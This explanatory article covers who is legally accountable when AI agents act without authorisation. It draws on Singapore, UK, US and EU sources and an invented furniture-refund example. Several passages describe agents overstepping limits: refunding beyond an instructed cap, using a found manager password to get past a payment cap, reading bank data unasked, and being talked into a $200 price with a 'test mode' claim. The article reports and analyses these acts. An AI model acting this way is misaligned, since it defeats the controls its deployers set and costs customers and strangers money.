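# Accountability for unauthorised AI agent decisions: failed controls and model intent

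## What is an unauthorised action by an AI agent, and who could answer for it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as accounts, code and payments. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, file expense claims and pay refunds. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but when an agent makes a wrong payment, the money is already gone. Somebody has to answer for that payment even if nobody approved it. The candidates are the company that trained the model, the company that sold the product, the company that put the agent to work, and individuals inside each of them.

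Definitions of "agent" vary. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines an agent as a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four British regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), draws a similar line. It counts a system as an agent if it uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting, but not if it only looks things up.

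### From an instruction to a payment

In an invented example, a furniture retailer runs a refund agent on its website that is allowed to pay customers up to £200. A customer writes that a £2,000 sofa arrived with a broken frame and asks for the money back, and the agent pays the full £2,000.

The retailer had instructed the agent in ordinary English to check the order, refund up to £200 and pass anything larger to staff. The model receives those instructions together with the customer's message and a list of the tools it can use, one of which issues refunds. The model produces only text, so it cannot move money itself. Here it produces a tool call, a short structured request that specifies the refund tool, the order number and an amount of 2,000. Ordinary software around the model forwards this request to the retailer's payment provider, with a digital key that the retailer issued for the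 agent. The provider checks the key, finds that it covers refunds up to the original purchase price, and pays. Neither the software nor the provider checks the £200 limit, because the retailer wrote it only into the model's instructions.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to reach the goal. The retailer conflated the two. Its instruction about £200 restricted the agent's autonomy, but the action-space still included amounts up to the price of the sofa. IMDA recommends limits enforced by the surrounding system over limits that exist only as instructions to the model, which the agent may bypass or "forget".

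Plain instructions can also leave unclear what an agent is allowed to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. The survey proposes a separate layer that turns the request into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and rules about when a person must approve.

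A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or stops an unwanted act. Examples would be a £200 cap on the payment key or an alert to a manager after any large refund. An approval gate is a control that stops the agent at a set point until a person, or a rule set by a person, permits it to go on. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, combines a cap with human approval for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that credential, and blocks and records any that fall outside it.

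The approval chain is the sequence of people who approved the agent's use, its access, its limits and the particular act. At the furniture retailer, it might run from the head of customer service, who wanted the agent, through the engineer who issued the payment key, to the manager who set the £200 limit. Nobody approved the £2,000 payment itself. The audit log is a record of what the agent did, with which permissions, on whose instruction and when. Without one, the retailer could not tell whether the agent had exceeded its limit or a colleague had raised the limit that morning.

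### What "unauthorised" covers

An unauthorised action is one that an agent takes without approval from anyone entitled to give it, whether or not the system technically allowed it. IMDA uses the term in much the same way, and includes cases where an agent skips a human approval required by an instruction, a company policy or a standard procedure. The term covers three different situations.

In the sofa case, the agent exceeded its instructions but stayed within its technical permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls this "capability misuse". Its example is a cooking assistant that searches a user's medical records for dietary restrictions when the user asks for recipes. The assistant has permission to query the database and is still working on recipes, but nobody authorised it to query medical records for that purpose.

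Such actions can look helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals, and seven went beyond them. For example, the agent called an airport when the task included no call, and it read bank activity to help with a trip budget.

An unauthorised act does not need a victim or an attacker. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for this behaviour, includes cases where the user and the agent are both benign and the act does no direct harm, such as adding an unrequested reaction to one's own proposed code change. The benchmark lists 14 types of pressure that lead an agent to exceed its authorisation. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, and nine come from elsewhere in the agent's environment.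 Only two of the 14 types are malicious.

What an instruction permits is partly a matter of judgement, for human agents as well as AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the legal doctrine of implied authority, under which an agent may also do what it reasonably understands the task to need. Suppose someone tells an agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery that must arrive by 10 a.m. If the post has been unreliable, the agent probably has authority to use a courier that costs more than the post but less than $100, even though the instruction didn't mention couriers. Spending $150 would break an express limit. The sofa refund resembles the $150 delivery because the retailer had also stated a figure.

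An agent can also exceed its permissions. Suppose the payment provider had enforced the £200 cap, and the agent had found a manager's password in a shared folder and used it to pay the rest. Security researchers distinguish this from the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own wide access on behalf of a user who has less. If a customer asks for a neighbour's order history and the refund agent supplies it, the agent may well have permission to open every order, but the customer has no right to see the neighbour's. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It matters to investigators whether the agent got round a barrier, as it did with the manager's password, or met none, as in the original sofa refund.

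In the remaining situation, the agent does exactly what its user asked, but an outsider had forbidden it. The leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw the order out on 4 August. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

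That ruling depended largely on the technical arrangement. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser runs on the shopper's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. An agent that ran on its vendor's computers and logged in from there might fare worse. Amazon can also still set rules in its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the decision concerns who accessed Amazon's site and does not establish that a shopper's consent outweighs a website's refusal.

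### The parties and what each can see

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. It decides what the model learns to do and to refuse, and which tests it must pass before release. The developer knows the model's general weaknesses better than anyone else, but would ordinarily know nothing about a furniture shop's £200 rule.

The vendor sells customers a model or a product built on one, and may also be the developer. It chooses the default settings and decides whether the product offers spending caps, approval gates and logs. IMDA warns that a company that buys an agent may struggle to learn what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. It advises such companies to ask for keys with narrow permissions and logs of tool calls, and to give the agent less to do if the vendor cannot supply them.

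The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems, data or money. In the example, this is the retailer, which decided to automate refunds, issued the payment key and chose who, if anyone, would check the results. Different people inside the organisation make these decisions. In IMDA's illustration, board members and executives define the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security staff set baseline safeguards, and the employees who use the agent follow the rules and report faults.

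The user gives the agent its task. The user may be a customer, as in the sofa example, or an employee of the deployer, as with most coding agents. A customer sees little beyond the conversation, while an employee may see more and may be the person who presses "approve" at a gate.

An outsider affected by an agent has no say in how it works and usually sees only the result, such as missing money or strange traffic on a website. Most outsiders also lack the good lawyers and terms of service that Amazon had when it was the outsider.

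One company can hold several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own refund agent on another company's model acts as both vendor and deployer, and an AI company that uses its own model to work on its own code is both developer and deployer. More often, separate companies hold the roles, and each can blame the others. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem". It responds, in a paper that it says is not a statement of policy, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law.

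### Three ways of answering for an act

"Accountability" can mean compensation for a victim, a sanction from a regulator, or discipline and correction inside the organisation. Who is accountable for an event can depend on which of these is meant.

If the sofa really was broken, the customer may well have had a legal right to the £2,000. In that case the customer has lost nothing, and a consumer regulator has little to complain about. But the agent ignored the retailer's internal limit and will do so again, perhaps for someone whose sofa is fine. The remedy is for the retailer to cap what the agent's key can pay out and find out why the person who issued the key set no cap.

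If the agent instead wrongly refused refunds to hundreds of customers with broken sofas, each refusal would keep the retailer's spending under £200, but the retailer's legal position would be far worse. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate the customers.

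The retailer might then try to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract, which settles who pays between the two companies. The contract does not bind consumers or regulators, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in an analysis covered in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

### The standards of liability

Compensation depends on what a claimant has to prove. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers, recently published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which restates existing law on harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts. It starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person, so liability must fall on people or companies.

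Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Suppose the refund agent mixes up two account numbers and takes the £2,000 from a stranger's card. To win a negligence claim, the stranger must show that the retailer owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused a foreseeable loss. The duty may be the hardest part to show, because English courts hesitate to impose one for purely financial loss. Foreseeability would be easier, at least against a retailer that knew its payment key had no cap. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

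Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. If it covered the refund agent, the stranger would need to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the retailer or vendor was careless. Strict liability probably does not cover the agent in Britain, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently applies to AI only inside physical products such as robots, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. If no one is at fault and strict liability does not apply, the stranger may have to bear the loss.

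Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong that another committed. The retailer cannot be vicariously liable for the agent, because the agent is not a person who can commit a wrong. The CMA's comparison between agents and employees does not contradict this, because consumer law places its duties directly on the business. The retailer could be vicariously liable for a clerk who carelessly approved the £2,000 at an approval gate.

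Some offences and claims also require human intent, meaning the knowledge, purpose or recklessness of a person or company. For example, the refund agent might falsely tell customers that they have no right to a refund for a broken sofa. That would be deceit only if the developer or user intended the false statement or was reckless about its truth, and also intended customers to believe it. Without such intent, the retailer could still be liable for negligent misrepresentation because it presented the agent as speaking on its behalf.

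Except for strict liability, these standards concern what the responsible people could have prevented and what they did before and during the event. A regulator's enquiries about testing and monitoring have the same focus, as does a sensible internal review. At the furniture shop, the people responsible could have capped the payment key at £200, but they relied on a line of instructions.

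## Why does the law not ask what the model intended?

If the stranger whose card the refund agent wrongly charged sues the furniture retailer, nobody in court has to establish what the model was trying to do, because its state of mind is not one of the elements of the claim (the facts the stranger has to prove). An AI system is not a legal person, so the stranger cannot sue it and a regulator cannot fine it. The duties that protect the stranger therefore fall on people and companies. Most of those duties concern what they did and what happened as a result, and a company can breach them while meaning well.

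Where an offence or claim does require intent, it must be human intent. AI systems are not legal persons under current law, though some lawyers would like to change that.

### The program as an instrument

In the United States, the usual authority on agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a buyer who orders stock for a shop. Both the principal, who gives the task, and the agent, who carries it out, must be persons, meaning they can hold rights and owe duties. A company is a person in this sense. A comment to section 1.04, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, excludes computer programs, grouping them with animals and inanimate objects as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

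DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, the user bears the same consequences as for any other faulty equipment, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the fault. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who is on a "frolic", the legal term for pursuing personal purposes outside the job, but DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program gives its user no such excuse. If courts did look into the refund agent's motives, the retailer might well benefit, because it could argue that the agent was pursuing a purpose of its own.

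Powell thinks the comment is out of date. It describes programs as they are "at present", and its sources concern software that follows fixed instructions in predictable surroundings. An autonomous system can respond to events that its designers did not anticipate, and today's agents fit that description far better than any software sold in 2006. Powell argues that agency law should recognise such systems as persons.

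The difficulties that Desai and Riedl (2026) describe in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* remain even as models become more capable. An agency relationship requires consent from both sides, and software cannot consent. Agency law also controls agents through penalties. A human buyer knows that if they exceed their authority, they may have to pay for the goods personally, lose wages or even face prosecution, whereas the refund agent has no wages to lose. Desai and Riedl would rather treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for instance by restricting what an agent can do through its interfaces with other companies' systems.

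Software might get something close to legal personality by another route. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to put an autonomous system in control of a limited liability company with no human members. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports that several American states already allow an AI system to operate such a company without continuous human oversight. The company would still be the legal person, so a claimant would sue it and not the software. State legislatures could also prevent this arrangement by amending their company laws.

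The best-known proposal to go further came from the European Parliament. Gervais and Nay quote its February 2017 resolution, which suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have "the status of electronic persons". The resolution was a recommendation to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, and the Commission never proposed such a status. In October 2020 the Parliament took the opposite position in a resolution on liability for AI, saying that any reform should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

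Companies are legal persons without minds, so an AI agent's lack of a mind cannot be the whole objection to treating it as a legal person. A better objection, from a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), is that an AI agent acts without a human officeholder, and sometimes no identifiable person is responsible for it. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace.

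Making the refund agent a legal person would not supply an officeholder, and the stranger would win a judgment against a defendant with no money to pay it. The law could require someone to fund the agent, but that would presumably be the retailer or its insurer, whom the stranger could have pursued in the first place.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on what the wrongdoer knew or meant. If software has no intentions, a company that replaced its staff with agents might try to avoid liability by saying that nobody had known or meant anything. To address this, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for other people, and propose holding the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards. An objective standard usually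 measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

Courts already have two ways of dealing with hidden or missing intentions. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat someone who knew that harm was substantially certain as having wanted it, or they can apply a standard of behaviour that doesn't depend on intention, as they do in negligence. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. Where a rule requires an intention, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This legal fiction would allow a claim against the humans to go ahead without anyone having to take a view on what goes on inside the program.

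The humans could be liable on several grounds. A company would be responsible for what an agent does on its behalf, so it could not escape a contract by arguing that it hadn't known what the agent was agreeing to. It would also be liable for carelessness in designing, training or supervising the agent. If a reasonable person would know that a program might cause harm, a company that hosts it for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Ayres and Balkin add a general rule that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

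Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when a user asks what crimes somebody has committed. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think that test makes no sense for a model, so they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a dishonest journalist. Its designers would be liable if they were negligent in choosing the training material, filtering the output or testing the system.

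A negligence standard would change the law as well as restate it. Negligence is easier to prove than recklessness, so the company behind the model would face a stricter rule than a newspaper does. Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by arguing that subjective tests exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove that the speaker understood the fear the words would cause, partly so that other people would not censor themselves. A program has no such freedom and cannot be frightened into silence. But its developer might fear liability and make the model refuse questions about public figures. This objection is much weaker for the refund agent, because nobody loses anything of value if fear of liability leads a retailer to prevent mistaken charges.

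### Agents that write down a purpose

Agents now often write out long reasoning as they work. Suppose the refund agent had written that the account number did not match the order, but that the customer was angry and a quick payment would close the case. That looks like a decision to risk a stranger's money, which is harder to compare to a fax machine malfunctioning.

Gervais and Nay think this kind of behaviour makes it a mistake to dismiss the question of AI intent, as they say Ayres and Balkin do. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a farmer claimed that signing a contract to sell the farm had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because the farmer's words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. Criminal courts infer purpose from repeated conduct, and they convict companies, which have no minds.

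Gervais and Nay also looked for such outward signs in AI agents. In one experiment, they told an agent to build a working web server with a login system and tested whether it kept pursuing this goal through a series of failures. In another, they had agents negotiate with each other under broad instructions to see whether the agents came up with strategies that nobody had programmed. They report evidence of persistence and new strategies, but do not take either as proof of consciousness.

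They still conclude that people should answer for what agents do. They distinguish status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (who the law treats as having done an act). A court might treat the refund agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, but it would attribute the conduct to the retailer.

Contract law already works roughly this way. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin quote allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to Gervais and Nay, the necessary intent comes from the company's decision to use the program for transactions. The two pairs of scholars largely agree about who should pay, although they disagree about whether "intention" is a useful word for what an agent does.

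The agent's remark about the account number would change little in the stranger's negligence claim. The retailer had let the agent move money with no check that the account belonged to the order, and whether that was careless doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. But if the agent had been writing similar things for weeks and a manager had read them, the stranger could use them to show that the retailer should have foreseen the mistake. The court would then be considering what the manager knew. It would also have to decide how far to trust the agent's text as evidence, which is difficult in any investigation.

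### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A company might point to the agent's apparent purpose and argue that the agent, not the company, made the decision. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed as AB 316, has barred that argument in civil cases since 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the bill as a response to cases in which chatbots had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, but the bill's wording is much broader.

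The section covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff blames for harm. In the furniture example, this would include the developer that trained the model, a vendor that adapted it and the retailer that used it. A dealer that resold the product unchanged might argue that it had done none of these things. Public.law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. This definition clearly includes an agent that issues refunds.

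None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They keep their other defences, some of which the section lists, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows. If the retailer traded in California and the stranger sued it there, it could still argue about:

- **Causation.** The retailer could produce evidence that the agent had sent the right account number and the payment provider had charged the wrong card.
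- **Foreseeability.** It could argue that no reasonable company would have expected an error of this kind.
- **The fault of others.** It could show that the vendor had shipped a faulty update, and ask the court to put some or all of the blame there.

Section 1714.46 removes a defence but does not itself make anybody liable. The stranger would still need a legal basis for the claim, usually negligence. According to the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, the Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In a negligence claim, a stranger who proved that the agent took the money, but not that the retailer had been careless, would lose with or without AB 316. The section also does not affect criminal cases.

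It is uncertain how much the ban will change. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls it "narrow but targeted" and says that some AI developers had already attempted the banned defence. A defendant can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but can still make much of the same argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

The second version is harder to sustain because the stranger's lawyers could ask what the retailer's tests had shown, whether the vendor had warned of such errors and why the payment system did not check account numbers. A company that had never tested its agent would struggle to persuade a court that the error was unforeseeable.

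### Legal duties for the agent itself

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, would impose legal duties on agents as well as on the people behind them. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break important laws, even on the user's orders. The proposal is meant for future agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about agents that exercise government power.

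The law currently imposes duties only on persons. As O'Keefe (2025) puts it in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, saying that AI systems should follow the law is therefore a bit like saying that cows or rocks should. O'Keefe considers two solutions to this problem.

Under the "actual" approach, the law would impose duties on agents themselves. An agent would become a "legal actor", which can take actions of its own and owes duties but need not have any rights. *Law-Following AI* defends the idea of duties without rights by comparing it to the reverse case of a small child, who has legal rights but few duties. If the refund agent lied to customers about their right to a refund, the agent itself would have broken the law.

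Under the "fictive" approach, the agent would have no duties. "The agent broke consumer law" would mean that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe sees attractions in this approach, which needs no new legal category and probably matches what people mean when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. Lawyers already reason similarly about the King of England. He may be immune from prosecution, but they can still call his acts lawful or unlawful.

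O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties, mainly because the comparison with humans may not always work. An agent might copy itself, talk to hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to say whether a human who did that would have broken the law. The fictive approach also fails for any new law that applies only to AI, since no human could break it. O'Keefe also wants to leave open the option of giving agents rights later, which would be easier if the law already recognised them as legal actors.

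Another of O'Keefe's reasons is that if the refund agent owed duties of its own, it could commit a wrong, and courts could hold the retailer vicariously liable, which they cannot do now. The stranger would have to prove that the agent committed a wrong, but not that the retailer was careless.

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the gap in current law with a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a medical order to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a "person". The medical staff were deceived, and the example assumes that the state is immune. The prisoner might still sue the officials who installed the system, but would have to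 prove their own fault.

Legislators could fill this gap more simply by making whoever deploys an agent strictly liable for certain harms, without deciding whether software can owe duties. O'Keefe also accepts that courts could apply vicarious liability through the fictive approach. The case for actual duties therefore depends mainly on how much agents come to differ from humans.

Giving agents duties would also raise the question of what an agent intended, which current law avoids, because many laws apply only to someone who acted with a particular state of mind. *Law-Following AI* suggests that courts could infer an agent's knowledge or intent from the information it received, its instructions, its written reasoning or studies of the model's inner workings. Alternatively, legislators could write offences for AI that require no mental state. For example, an agent would break a rule against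 deceptive selling if it made a false statement and a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

The companies behind the agent would have their own duty to ensure that it was designed to follow the law. Legislators could apply this duty to developing, possessing, deploying or using an agent. If an agent without such a design caused harm, the company might have to pay compensation, and perhaps punitive damages if the company had been reckless. Courts might also cancel contracts that the agent had obtained unlawfully.

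*Law-Following AI* proposes requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone can deploy it for sensitive government work. Its proposals for private companies are much more tentative and include milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them. A furniture retailer could at least read those disclosures before giving an agent a payment key.

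## When is the company that deployed the agent liable?

Customers usually have the easiest claims against the company that deployed the agent, because the company chose to deal with them through it. Strangers generally have to prove that the company was careless. People who use their own agents for tasks such as shopping or booking a restaurant may have to bear the loss themselves.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

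In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for the flights and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

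In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

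The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was a customer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

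Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. As Business Law Today points out, the decision came from a tribunal rather than a court. The tribunal also had little evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would have a defence.

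The tribunal's answer to the separate-entity argument applies equally to an agent that takes actions. The refund agent is part of the furniture retailer's business, just as the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. The rest of the claim is harder to apply to such an agent because it depends on a customer having relied on a statement. The stranger whose card the refund agent wrongly charged had no dealings with the retailer and did not rely on any statement.

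Moffatt's damages equalled what they would have saved if the chatbot had been right. A customer can sometimes get the same result under contract law, without having to prove that the company was careless.

### Sales that nobody approved

Suppose the furniture retailer opens an American website, where a sales agent is allowed to offer discounts of up to 10%. The agent sells a $2,000 sofa for $200.

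If a human salesperson had done this, the customer could rely on apparent authority, which is the authority an outsider may reasonably assume from how the company presented its representative. The retailer would have put the salesperson in charge of sales, and customers could not have known about the 10% limit. American agency law does not count software as an agent, so courts could apply this doctrine to the sales agent only by analogy. They would ask whether the retailer's own conduct had made $200 a believable price. A clearance sale might have made it believable, but not to a customer who got the price by telling the agent that it was in test mode.

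The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, makes the analogy largely unnecessary. Section 14, the source of the Connecticut rule, lets two programs form a contract that no individual has reviewed, and lets an "electronic agent" form one with a person. The drafters were thinking of software that follows preset programming, but in their official comments they foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" to include it. The $200 sale therefore probably creates a contract, even though nobody at the retailer approved it.

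Section 10 of UETA deals with errors, but it mostly helps the customer. A customer who typed 11 sofas instead of one could cancel the order if the agent gave no chance to correct it. The customer would have to notify the retailer promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. The retailer cannot use this right, because it belongs only to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and here the retailer's own agent made the mistake. Two businesses can also agree on a procedure for catching errors. If only one of them follows it, that business can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. If neither rule applies, the retailer has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

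American courts can release a party from a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal much worse for that party, and was not a risk the party had taken on. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's Supreme Court let a dealer out of the sale of a used Jaguar that a newspaper had advertised for $25,995 instead of $37,995, even though the buyer had not noticed the error. The furniture retailer's discount is far larger, and a customer who ordered 30 sofas to resell would struggle to claim that they had suspected nothing.

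But the newspaper's error was a misprint. If the sales agent agreed to $200 after long haggling, the retailer wrongly believed that the agent would follow its instructions. A court might well decide that the retailer took that risk when it let the agent set prices without a minimum.

If the customer also uses an agent, it is harder to say who had reason to know of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one company's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether the seller had known of the buyers' mistake, the court looked at what the seller's programmer had known when writing the program. That made sense for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A shopping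 agent built on a language model can devise a bargaining strategy that nobody wrote, so its programmer's knowledge is much weaker evidence of what anyone knew about a particular deal.

### Careless deployment

A stranger has no contract with the retailer, so they usually have to sue for negligence. Proving that the retailer owed them a duty of care is often the main obstacle if the loss is purely financial, but it is much easier if the agent caused physical injury or damaged property.

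To decide whether the retailer was careless, a court would compare the precautions it took with those it could have taken. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose checking account numbers before each payment would cost the retailer £5,000 a year, and a serious mix-up would cost strangers £100,000. If the chance of a mix-up were 1% a year, the expected loss would be £1,000 and the retailer could reasonably skip the check. If it were 10%, the expected loss would be £10,000 and skipping the check would be careless. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why news of other companies' accidents matters, since a retailer that has read about similar mix-ups can no longer assume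 that the chance is 1%.

Reports of incidents involving agents are becoming easier to find. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, cites a public record that the security firm Manifold launched in October. It lists 59 incidents since July 2025, of which 42 came to light in the latest four months. A security control detected only 11 of them, so a company would be unwise to assume it will notice when its own agent goes wrong. The figures do not show how often agents fail, because they omit the number of agents in use.

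A deployer can still argue that it could not have known of the risk. Half of the incidents took 70 days or more to come to light, and a court should judge the deployer by what was public when its own agent acted. The earlier incidents must also be similar enough to the deployer's own to have warned it. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was badly burned when a paraffin lamp that workmen had left in the street exploded. Britain's highest court held that burns from such a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, a retailer could be liable even if it did not foresee exactly how its agent would confuse two accounts. But reports of coding agents deleting databases would give the retailer little warning about refunds, far less than its own logs of near misses would.

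Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried one. In an analysis covered by PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care that seems reasonable now may look negligent once industry standards are established.

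The stranger must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. A check at the retailer could not have prevented it if the payment provider made the mistake. If the retailer's agent followed instructions hidden in a customer's message, blaming the attacker would be a poor defence if such attacks were well known and the retailer had done nothing to guard against them.

### Should software count as an employee?

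The retailer can be vicariously liable for its clerks but not for its refund agent. Even if the retailer took every reasonable precaution with both, a stranger who loses money because a clerk carelessly confused two account numbers can recover it from the retailer. A stranger who loses the same amount because the agent made that mistake recovers nothing. The retailer could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with the agent, which is the result that Ayres and Balkin want to avoid.

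In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission on liability and new technologies proposed closing the gap by making businesses liable for autonomous technology used in place of a human helper to the same extent as they would be for the helper. A court would judge the technology by the standard expected of people until machines outperformed people at the task, and then by the performance of comparable machines on the market. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can say what a careless program is, though a court would still have to compare refund agents with one another.

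Opponents reasonably argue that legislatures should make this change rather than courts. Courts would have to define a wrong that software can commit and decide whether an agent can go on a "frolic". A legislature could avoid both problems by imposing strict liability, but that may take years, and third parties will bear some losses in the meantime.

PYMNTS reports that a US court let discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, go ahead on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. But the defendant is Workday itself, and agency law readily treats companies as agents. The case does not settle whether employers are liable for software as they are for staff, though it may widen vendors' liability.

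### When the user agrees and the website refuses

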